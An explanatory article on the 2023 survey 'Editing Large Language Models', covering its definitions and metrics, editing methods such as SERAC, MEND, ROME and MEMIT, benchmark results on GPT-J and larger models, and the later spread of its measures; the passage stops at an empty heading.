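# The 2023 survey "Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities"

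## What model editing is, and how the survey classified its methods

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them implicitly in its parameters, the millions or billions of numerical weights that turn an input into an output, so there is no entry for "prime minister of the UK" that someone could open and correct.

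In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues defined model editing, sorted the existing methods into families and tested them side by side. Seven of the eight authors worked at Zhejiang University and the eighth at the National University of Singapore. The paper first came out as a preprint on 22 May 2023, and the final version appeared that December in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Many editing methods already existed, but Yao and colleagues noted that they had not been compared under uniform conditions, which made it hard to know which method suited which job.

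Language models go out of date and make mistakes, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their project's web page gives examples from GPT-3, which named Mike Pence as the current US vice president after he had left office and put the star Arneb in the wrong constellation. Retraining on fresh text could fix both errors, but it is expensive, which is a reason to edit the model instead. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) put the training of one model, LLaMA, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, more than $2.4 million and over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

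The obvious simple fixes have problems. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transformer-Patcher* that a lookup table that overrides bad answers stops working when a user rephrases the question. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the corrected example, tends to overfit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that it damages unrelated answers and still fails on rephrasings. Putting the correction into the prompt sometimes works, but Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that a model's predictions do not always follow what the prompt contains.

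### The task

An edit starts from a pair $(x_e, y_e)$, where $x_e$ is an input and $y_e$ is the output the model should give but does not. For example, suppose a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Theresa May" while Boris Johnson is prime minister. Then $x_e$ is the question and $y_e$ is "Boris Johnson".

The edit should reach further than that one string of words. The editing scope, $I(x_e, y_e)$, is the set of inputs whose answers ought to change, and $O(x_e, y_e)$ is the set of inputs unrelated to the edit. Yao and colleagues define the edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ piece by piece:

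$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = y_e \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in } I(x_e, y_e)$$

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in } O(x_e, y_e)$$

The top line assigns the same answer, $y_e$, to everything in scope. That is right for "Who is the UK PM?" but wrong for "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", which the edit also affects and whose answer is "the UK". Mitchell and colleagues, from whom the survey takes the idea of scope, count such entailed questions as in scope, along with "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", whose answer is "false". The survey's definition therefore in effect covers only an edit and its paraphrases. Consequences of an edit fit neither line, and the survey covers them later with a separate measure, portability.

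### Three measures

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact question that was the target of the edit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'_e, y'_e \sim \{(x_e, y_e)\}}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = y'_e\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and argmax picks the model's most probable output. If the edited model answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson", the edit scores 1. The set under the expectation has only one member, so each edit scores either 0 or 1. The percentages in the literature are averages over many edits.

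Generalization uses the same formula with a different set of questions, the equivalence neighbourhood $N(x_e, y_e)$, which holds rephrasings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'_e, y'_e \sim N(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = y'_e\}$$

Generalization is the share of rephrasings of the edited question, such as "Who is the UK PM?", for which the model gives the new answer. If it answers "Boris Johnson" to eight out of ten rephrasings, generalization for this edit is 0.8.

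Locality, which some papers call specificity, is how often answers to unrelated questions stay as they were:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'_e, y'_e \sim O(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = f_\theta(y \mid x'_e)\}$$

For the prime minister edit, "What team does Messi play for?" is a suitable question for testing locality. The score depends only on whether the edit changes the answer, so a model that gives the same wrong club before and after the edit is perfectly local.

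Earlier papers did not all define locality this way. Huang and colleagues require the edited model to be accurate on unrelated inputs, while Mitchell and colleagues use the KL divergence between the original and edited models, which measures how far the whole probability distribution over answers has moved. An edit that shifts many probabilities slightly without changing any top answer would look harmless on the first measure but not on the second. That difference alone makes it risky to compare locality scores across papers, and it supports the survey's case for a common definition.

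### Two paradigms and four families

The survey's first division is whether a method changes the model's original weights. Each side then splits in two.

| Paradigm | Family | Methods | Training before the first edit? | Many edits at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves parameters | Memory-based | SERAC, IKE | SERAC yes, IKE no | SERAC yes, IKE no |
| Preserves parameters | Additional parameters | T-Patcher, CaliNET, GRACE | No | CaliNET yes, T-Patcher no |
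| Modifies parameters | Locate-then-edit | KN, ROME, MEMIT | No | MEMIT yes, KN and ROME no |
| Modifies parameters | Meta-learning | KE, MEND | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns follow the survey's comparison, which omits GRACE. Short accounts often leave out the additional-parameters family. For example, *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites the survey for the view that editing methods mostly either train a network to produce updates or trace facts to particular neurons. T-Patcher, which belongs to the additional-parameters family, does neither. The family deserves its own row because its methods make edits inside the network, as ROME does, but leave the original weights unchanged, as SERAC does.

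Most of these methods work on the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's vector separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many editing papers describe this layer as a store of facts, in which the first matrix holds keys that match certain inputs and the second holds the values returned when a key matches.

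### Editing without touching the weights

SERAC, the method that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, wraps the base model in three extra parts. There is a memory of edits, kept as plain text. There is a scope classifier. And there is a counterfactual model, a small second language model that answers as though a given edit were true. A new question $x'$ goes through these steps:

1. The scope classifier compares $x'$ with every edit in memory and outputs, for each, a probability that $x'$ falls within its scope.
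2. SERAC takes the edit with the highest probability, $\beta$.
3. If $\beta < 0.5$, the base model answers as usual.
4. If $\beta \geq 0.5$, the counterfactual model receives the edit and the question together, and its answer is final.

Of the classifier's two versions, the one that needs less compute turns the edit and the question into vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as a log-probability. If this is taken literally, a question passes the 0.5 threshold when its vector is within $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$ of the edit's vector. The classifier and the counterfactual model, both small networks, are trained separately on sample edits with in-scope and out-of-scope questions. The classifier learns to label in-scope pairs 1 and out-of-scope pairs 0, and the counterfactual model learns to give high probability to the right in-scope answer.

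SERAC's training questions can include entailed ones, so its design doesn't limit it to paraphrases. It can also edit opinions as well as facts. The edit "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative" made a chatbot that had been positive about bananas say they were too sweet. The weak point is step 4, where the base model plays no part in the answer. In the survey's setup for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, a counterfactual model with 162 million parameters answered every in-scope question, so any answer that needed the edit plus some other fact depended on what the small model contained.

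IKE, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, also stores edits in a memory but doesn't use a second model to answer in place of the original. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of large models to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains the new fact and a set of demonstrations, each made of another new fact, a question and an answer. "Copy" demonstrations repeat the question that the new fact answers. "Update" demonstrations rephrase that question and give the same new answer. "Retain" demonstrations pair a new fact with an unrelated question and its old answer. For example, one pairs the new fact that Messi plays tennis with the question of who produced Google, and the answer is still Larry Page. A retriever picks the demonstrations most similar to the edit, 32 of them in the survey's tests, and places the closest match last.

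IKE's three kinds of demonstrations correspond to reliability, generalization and locality. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines in-context editing by them. Unlike SERAC, IKE has no separate component to determine whether a question is related to the edit. It places the new fact before every question, and the model itself has to distinguish related questions from unrelated ones.

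T-Patcher puts the gate inside the network. Huang and colleagues freeze all the original weights and add one neuron, or "patch", to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake. A patch has a key $k_p$, a bias $b_p$ and a value $v_p$. For an incoming vector $q$ the layer's output becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

where Act is the layer's nonlinear function. When $a_p$ is zero, the layer behaves exactly as before. When it is positive, the patch adds a multiple of $v_p$, and because this is the last layer, no later one can cancel the effect.

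The patch is trained to activate on the mistake and on little else, using a loss with three terms. The edit loss is the ordinary training loss on the corrected answer. The activation loss, $\exp(-q_e \cdot k_p - b_p)$, shrinks as the patch responds more strongly to $q_e$, the vector of the mistake. The memory loss penalises the patch for responding to a saved random sample of vectors from earlier inputs, or for responding to them nearly as strongly as it does to $q_e$. Locality therefore depends on how well that sample represents the other questions a user might ask.

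In "one neuron per mistake", a mistake by a model that generates text is one wrong token (a word or piece of a word). The method counts wrong tokens under teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier words of the answer in place of its own. Each wrong token gets its own patch, and the survey allowed up to five patches per edit.

The two other methods in this family differ mainly in the form of what they add. CaliNET adds a small block of neurons that handles several edits together. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one chosen layer. Each entry has a key (the internal vector that the faulty input produced), a value tuned by gradient descent to produce the right answer, and a radius. If a new input's vector is within the radius of its nearest key, that key's value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the layer runs normally. When a later edit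 is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

### Rewriting the weights

The meta-learning family trains a separate network, called a hypernetwork, to produce weight changes. KE, the older of the family's two methods, uses a recurrent network to predict the update for each edit. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues in 2021, starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on $(x_e, y_e)$ would use. That gradient shows which weights matter for the answer, but applying it directly causes overfitting, so MEND trains its hypernetwork to transform it first.

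The obstacle is size. A weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has a gradient with $d^2$ entries. Even a plain linear map from that gradient to a simple update would need $2d^3$ parameters, or two trillion when $d$ is 10,000. MEND gets round this with a piece of algebra. For a single token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A matrix of this form has rank one, and $2d$ numbers describe it completely. The edit then runs as follows:

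1. Compute the fine-tuning loss on $(x_e, y_e)$ and collect $u$ and $\delta$ at each editable layer.
2. Pass them through a small editor network, which returns new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
3. Update the weights to $\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a learned step size, summing over tokens when there are several.

The editor network begins as the identity function, so before any training MEND is the same as fine-tuning. Training then samples an edit, applies it and scores the result with two losses. One is the negative log-probability of the new answer to a rephrased question, and the other is the KL divergence between the old and new models on a random unrelated question. MEND therefore trains directly for generalization and locality, which helps with edits like those in its training set but is less likely to help with edits unlike them. *HiEdit*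 (2026), a method for long runs of edits, still uses the decomposition and feeds its editor networks the same two vectors.

Locate-then-edit methods use no editor network and start by finding where a fact is stored. KN (Knowledge Neurons) uses gradients to find individual neurons that strongly influence an answer, then alters the matching rows of the second feed-forward matrix. ROME treats the whole matrix as the place where facts are stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues chose where to edit by running an experiment called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of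 the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position, so ROME edits one of them in the middle of the network.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a value. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches the second matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random opening texts. Gradient descent finds the value $v_*$: the output which, at that point in the network, makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". What remains is to change the matrix $W$ so that it sends $k_*$ to $v_*$ and disturbs the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

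$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is least squares with an equality constraint. Assume that training left $W$ as the best fit for the old pairs, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector, for the constraint gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtract the first equation from the second, write $C$ for $KK^\top$, and the solution is

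$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The old values $V$ have dropped out, so ROME doesn't need a list of what the model knows. It needs only $C$, which its inventors estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. ROME also assumes that $C$ is invertible, which caused problems in the survey's tests.

A two-dimensional case shows what the update does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, with $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

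$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as the edit requires, and still sends $(0,1)$ to itself. But it now sends the key $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. In general, an edit changes the output for a key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so it affects every key for which that product is not zero.

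The matrix $C$ determines which keys keep their old outputs after an edit. Suppose the keys in the store had been $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Then $C$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the same calculation gives a $\hat W$ with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The key $(1,1)$ keeps its old output, and the edit instead changes the output for $(0,1)$, where nothing is stored. A real layer holds far more associations than it has dimensions, so it has no unused direction like this to absorb the side effects of every edit.

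ROME inserts one fact at a time, and in one direction only: a change to where the Space Needle stands does not change what the model says when asked for Seattle's landmark. MEMIT, its successor, handles thousands of facts together. Meng and colleagues drop the hard constraint and put the new pairs into the same sum of squared errors as the old ones. With the new keys and values as the columns of $K_1$ and $M_1$, the change to the matrix is

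$$\Delta = (M_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, scaled by a factor that sets how much the old associations count. On the first example above, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, this sends $k_*$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. A single layer may therefore store a new fact only in part.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that each new fact requires at layer 8, then changes the layers in order from layer 3, recomputing the model's internal states after each change. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the required one, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, where the change is meant to close the rest.

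## What the survey's experiments found in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested nine editing methods, with fine-tuning as a baseline, on T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Earlier studies had typically used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on larger ones. T5-XL has an encoder, which processes the input, and a separate decoder, which generates the answer. GPT-J has only a decoder, like most current language models.

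The edits came from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of questions and answers. Its rephrasings come from back-translation (translating a question into another language and back), and its locality questions come from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering dataset. CounterFact consists of false statements to insert, such as "Windows 98 was a product of IBM", to which the model initially assigns a low probability. Its locality prompts ask about the same relation for a similar subject, such as who developed Windows Media Center, so they are much closer to the edit than ZsRE's.

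For the main results, Yao and colleagues made one edit, scored the model, and undid the edit before making the next, so each score is for a model with a single changed fact.

### Single edits

These are the results on GPT-J for fine-tuning and the six methods that did best, in per cent:

| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality |
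|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 99.61 | 72.67 | 35.57 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.24 | 100.00 | 83.98 | 8.37 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |

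On CounterFact, fine-tuning beat ROME on reliability (99.90 against 99.80) and generalization (97.53 against 86.63), but its locality was 1.02, compared with 93.61 for ROME. After a single fine-tuning edit, GPT-J changed its answer to almost every question about a similar subject. KE had the opposite problem on ZsRE, where it preserved 94.18% of unrelated answers but made only 6.60% of the edits. Any method that changes almost nothing will score high on locality.

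The comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect. To make it fair, Yao and colleagues trained only the layer that, according to their main text, ROME's procedure picks out. Their appendix lists this as layer 21, whereas MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, so fine-tuning and ROME may have changed different parts of the network. The researchers also didn't limit how far fine-tuning could move the weights, which probably explains some of the damage.

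T-Patcher's locality drops from 96.24 on ZsRE to 8.37 on CounterFact. In a preprint version of the survey, Yao and colleagues suggest that the method is vulnerable to sentences that resemble the edit but are unrelated to it. CounterFact's locality prompts are sentences of this kind, so a high locality score on ZsRE is weak evidence of how a method handles questions close to the edit. IKE has low locality on both datasets because, according to the survey, the fact it places before every question can affect unrelated answers.

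Results also depended on the model. ROME and MEMIT did not work on T5-XL. T-Patcher's reliability on ZsRE was 30.52 on T5-XL, compared with 97.12 on GPT-J, perhaps because it patches the decoder while the encoder still holds the old fact. MEND did better on rephrasings than on the edited question (89.80 against 78.80 on ZsRE), possibly because its training loss uses rephrased questions. KN, CaliNET and KE had looked promising on small models but performed poorly on both T5-XL and GPT-J.

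Some figures changed between the preprint and the published version. For GPT-J on ZsRE, the preprint reports a reliability of 45.60 for MEND, while the published version reports 98.15. The preprint also reports perfect locality for ROME on both datasets. Comparisons between a new method and the survey's results therefore depend on which version is used.

### Larger models

Yao and colleagues also tried ROME, MEMIT and IKE on two larger models, OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. On GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME did about as well as on GPT-J, with 99.80 reliability, 85.45 generalization and 94.54 locality on CounterFact, but on OPT-13B its reliability was 36.85 and its generalization 2.86. MEMIT's reliability was 87.22 on GPT-NeoX-20B and 4.95 on OPT-13B.

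The survey's explanation for OPT-13B is that ROME's update needs the inverse of $C = KK^\top$, which did not exist for that model. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that $C$ is a sum of terms $kk^\top$, one for each sampled key, and is invertible only if the keys include as many linearly independent vectors as a key has dimensions. GPT-J therefore requires 16,384 linearly independent keys.

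A large sample does not guarantee this. Suppose one neuron in the layer were zero on every sampled text. Every key would then have a zero in that position, and $C$ would have a row of zeros. In two dimensions, if every stored key is a multiple of $(1,0)$, then $C$ is a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has no inverse, so ROME's formula gives no answer for any edit.

When the matrix could not be inverted, Yao and colleagues tried approximating the solution by least squares, but the results were poor. Gupta and colleagues met the same problem in Llama-2-7B when they sampled few keys, and they fixed it by adding a small regularisation term to the matrix. They did not test OPT, so it is unclear whether their fix would have made ROME work there. OPT-13B may also have been hard to edit for other reasons. IKE does not invert a matrix, yet its reliability on CounterFact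 was 49.71 on OPT-13B, against 99.61 on GPT-J and 98.64 on GPT-NeoX-20B. Yao and colleagues attribute this to OPT's weaker in-context learning.

Yao and colleagues also write that IKE's generalization and locality decline as models grow. Their table only partly supports this. From GPT-J to GPT-NeoX-20B, IKE's generalization on CounterFact fell from 72.67 to 67.67, but its locality rose from 35.57 to 43.03.

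### Time and memory

MEND took 0.51 seconds to make ten CounterFact edits to GPT-J on two V100 graphics processors. SERAC took 5.31 seconds, fine-tuning 35.94, MEMIT 143.2 and ROME 147.2. T-Patcher, which trains new neurons for each edit, took 1,864.74 seconds, or about 31 minutes.

These times exclude preparation. Training MEND on ZsRE took over 7 hours and more than 60 GB of graphics memory, and training SERAC took over 36 hours. ROME and MEMIT need no training, but they require computing $C$ for each layer they edit. Gupta and colleagues put this at about 6 hours per layer for GPT-J on a single processor, and 36 hours for all of MEMIT's layers. ROME edits one layer, so its preparation time is close to MEND's training time, though the hardware was different.

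Most of that computation turned out to be unnecessary. The original procedure runs about 44 million tokens through the model. Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same editing scores on GPT-J with about 32,000 tokens, and even Llama-2-7B needed less than 0.3% of the original number. This cuts the preparation to minutes. They tested single edits and batches but not long sequences of edits, and they did not check whether the smaller sample harms the model's other abilities more.

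Ten edits are also too few to show MEMIT's speed. Meng and colleagues report that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 6.54 hours to compute the target vectors and 0.90 hours to update the weights. That is about 2.7 seconds per edit, compared with 14 seconds in the survey. Different hardware may account for part of the gap, but the most compute-intensive step of the update is a matrix inversion, and a batch needs only one inversion per layer, however many facts it contains.

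### Portability

The survey's main addition was a test of whether an edited model also answers correctly about the consequences of the edit. Yao and colleagues credit Jacques Thibodeau (2022) with arguing for such a test in *But is it really in Rome*, where he tested the editing method ROME, mostly on GPT-2. After he edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave directions to the tower past the Colosseum. But when he asked for the famous tower in Rome without naming it, the model answered "Colosseum", and it still gave the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris.

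Thibodeau found two other kinds of failure. When he edited the model to associate cheese with a different origin, the edit did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese, though it sometimes affected "cheddar" and other cheeses. He also changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered English when the prompt contained her name, but French when the prompt described her as the lead actress of one of her films. He concluded that a good benchmark should cover cases like these. The edit never carried over in the many examples where he swapped subject and object, but he warned that his results for related words varied with the wording.

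The survey turned these complaints into a measure. Portability is the share of related questions that the edited model answers correctly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'_e, y'_e \sim P(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = y'_e\}$$

The formula has the same form as generalization, but the questions come from a new set, $P(x_e, y_e)$. The correct answer $y'_e$ no longer has to be the edited answer $y_e$. There are three kinds of question:

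- **Replaced subject.** The question uses another name for the subject, such as "PR domain containing 16" for the gene PRDM16. The answer is the same as in the edit.
- **Reversed relation.** If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the test asks who Babur's son is.
- **One-hop.** The question requires the edited fact together with one other fact.

In the survey's example of a one-hop question, the edit changes the answer to "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model is then asked, "Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies?" To answer correctly, it has to combine the new fact with one it should already have, that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor. "Ann Arbor" scores 1, while "Dublin", which follows from the old fact, scores 0, even if the model always names the University of Michigan when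 asked directly which university he attended.

To produce such questions in bulk, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4:

1. They gave GPT-4 the original question, its subject and the new answer.
2. GPT-4 supplied a fact about the new answer, here that the University of Michigan is located in Ann Arbor.
3. It then wrote a question that mentions only the subject, with the linked fact supplying the answer.
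4. Yao and colleagues checked that the unedited model already had the linked fact, and dropped the question if it did not.
5. Human evaluators checked that the fact was accurate and the question fluent.

For the replaced-subject test, the researchers got other names for the subjects from Wikidata, or from GPT-4 when Wikidata had none. For the reversed test, they chose relations that make sense in reverse, such as spouse or father. The ZsRE part had 293 replaced-subject questions, 385 reversed ones and 1,037 one-hop ones.

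The filter in step 4 is meant to exclude facts the model didn't already know, so that wrong answers can be attributed to the edit, but it does this only roughly. According to the appendix, a fact counted as known if the right answer was among the model's ten most probable outputs, whereas portability requires it to be the most probable. A model that ranked Ann Arbor eighth before the edit would pass the filter and could then fail the test for reasons unrelated to the editing method.

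The answers to some questions may also not follow from the edit. In one worked example in the GPT-4 prompt, the edit changes the physician Armand Trousseau's area of work to jazz. The question is whom the members of his college band all admired, and the answer given is Miles Davis. A jazz musician need not admire Miles Davis, but step 5, as the survey describes it, would not catch the problem, because the linked fact, that Davis played jazz, is true and the question is readable.

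The published results for GPT-J, in per cent, are:

| Method | Replaced subject | Reversed relation | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |
| T-Patcher | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEND | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |

SERAC, which had scored about 90 or more on every earlier measure, falls to 17.79, 1.30 and 5.53. In the Watts Humphrey example, the scope classifier may fail to connect a question about a city with an edit about a university, in which case the unedited model answers "Dublin". If the classifier does connect them, the small counterfactual model answers, but it may not contain the university's location.

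On ZsRE, ROME correctly answers 94.90% of ordinary rephrasings but only 37.42% of questions that replace the subject's name with an alias. This is unsurprising, since ROME's key comes from the subject's name and a different name can produce a different key. T-Patcher and fine-tuning do much better on the alias questions, but perhaps because they apply the new answer too widely. Both changed most answers about similar subjects on CounterFact, and a method that does this will also give the new answer for an alias.

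IKE scores highest on the reversed test, with 92.96, and on the one-hop test, with 55.38, less than three points ahead of MEMIT. The reversed test suits IKE because the new fact is in the prompt and the model only has to read it in the other direction. ROME's 46.42 on reversed questions is harder to explain, because every reversed prompt that Thibodeau tried had failed. Yao and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly edit in one direction, and later researchers asked whether this style of scoring was too lenient.

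Two of the one-hop figures may belong to the other model. The preprint lists 1.34 for fine-tuning and 11.34 for MEND under T5-XL, and 1.94 and 0.08 under GPT-J. Both methods score poorly either way. *PropMEND* (2025), a later method, keeps MEND's design, but its training data includes questions about what follows from the new fact, so that the editor network learns to update the model's answers to those questions as well as to paraphrases.

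### Side effects

Yao and colleagues added three tests of what else an edit changes, all on GPT-J with CounterFact edits. The "other attributes" test checks a different property of the same subject. If an edit changes Grant Hill from a basketball player to a footballer, his nationality should stay the same. The "distracting context" test, which they took from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, puts the edited statement before an unrelated prompt, as in "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by". Each of the two tests has 804 cases.

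The "other task" test checks whether editing damages a model's general ability. The researchers made 100 edits in a row and then ran the model on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics with two options each. The option with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, counts as the model's answer.

| Method | Other attributes | Distracting context | PIQA after 100 edits |
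|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 84.13 | 66.04 | 75.33 |
| T-Patcher | 91.51 | 17.56 | 75.03 |
| SERAC | 99.50 | 39.18 | 74.84 |
| MEMIT | 86.78 | 60.47 | 74.62 |
| ROME | 78.94 | 50.35 | 52.12 |
| MEND | 73.50 | 32.96 | 48.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.88 | 9.48 | 49.56 |

PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores about 50. After 100 edits, fine-tuning, MEND and ROME all score close to that, which means the model had lost nearly all of its ability on this task. The three methods that leave the original weights alone score about 75, a fair estimate of unedited GPT-J's score. MEMIT changes the weights and still scores 74.62.

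ROME's result stands out because its locality after one edit was 93.61. A test that undoes every edit before making the next cannot detect damage that builds up. But ROME's 52.12 may reflect irregularities in its code more than the method itself, because the survey used the implementation that ROME's inventors had released. Earlier studies had found that certain single edits made the model collapse at once, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to those irregularities. With their corrected version they no longer saw collapse, even over long runs of edits.

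Most methods scored much lower with the distracting context than on the ordinary CounterFact locality test. ROME fell from 93.61 to 50.35 and SERAC from 98.89 to 39.18. The survey treats such drops as a sign of over-editing, but SERAC doesn't change the model's weights, so damaged weights can't explain its drop. A likelier cause is that the prompt now contains the edited sentence, so SERAC's scope classifier classifies the whole prompt as related to the edit. The false statement could also mislead the base model even without editing. IKE scored higher with the distracting context than on the ordinary test (66.04 against 35.57), and the survey points out that IKE always puts the new fact before the question anyway.

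### Limits of the experiments

Yao and colleagues list several limits. They lacked the computing power to test models above 20 billion parameters, and they left open whether methods that treat feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values would work on other architectures, such as Llama. Apart from PIQA and some separate tests of batch and sequential editing, their results are for one edit at a time. They tested only changes to facts. They did not test changing opinions, emotions or personality, editing across languages, or erasing information. Most of the methods need access to a model's internals, so they cannot edit models such as GPT-4 that outsiders can reach only through an interface. For those models, Yao and colleagues point to prompt-based methods.

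## How the survey's measures became standard and were challenged

Portability was the only new measure among the survey's four. Yao and colleagues took reliability, generalization and locality from earlier papers and gave each a single formula. Other researchers later used all four, probably in part because the survey's code made them easy to compute.

### How the measures spread

That code is part of EasyEdit, a Python package that the Zhejiang group first released in July 2023. A user chooses a model, an editing method and a list of edits, and the package returns scores from before and after each edit. Its documentation defines the four measures much as the survey does, and the package includes all three of the survey's portability tests. Two large conferences, AAAI and COLING, accepted the group's tutorials on knowledge editing for 2024.

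In January 2024 the group published a larger study, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), with a new benchmark called KnowEdit. The benchmark combines six existing datasets and covers several kinds of edit that the survey had left out, such as inserting recent facts, changing a chatbot's sentiment about a topic and erasing unwanted information.

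Two papers can use the same measure and still run different tests. EasyEdit's documentation gives two sets of ZsRE results for Llama-2-7B, the second of which uses the KnowEdit version of the dataset. SERAC's locality is 100.00 in the first set and 30.23 in the second, and ROME's is 99.63 and 53.67. The locality questions probably differ, since KnowEdit reorganised the data. Software errors also affected published scores. In November 2024 the group revised its KnowEdit results after fixing bugs related to ROME and MEMIT.

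Researchers were still using the measures in 2026, though often with new test questions. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports all four, but tests portability with multiple-choice questions and questions that chain several facts. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a dataset that is updated as real-world facts change. CRAFT divides locality into temporal and common-sense locality, and portability into composite and alias portability.

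### The Mirage study

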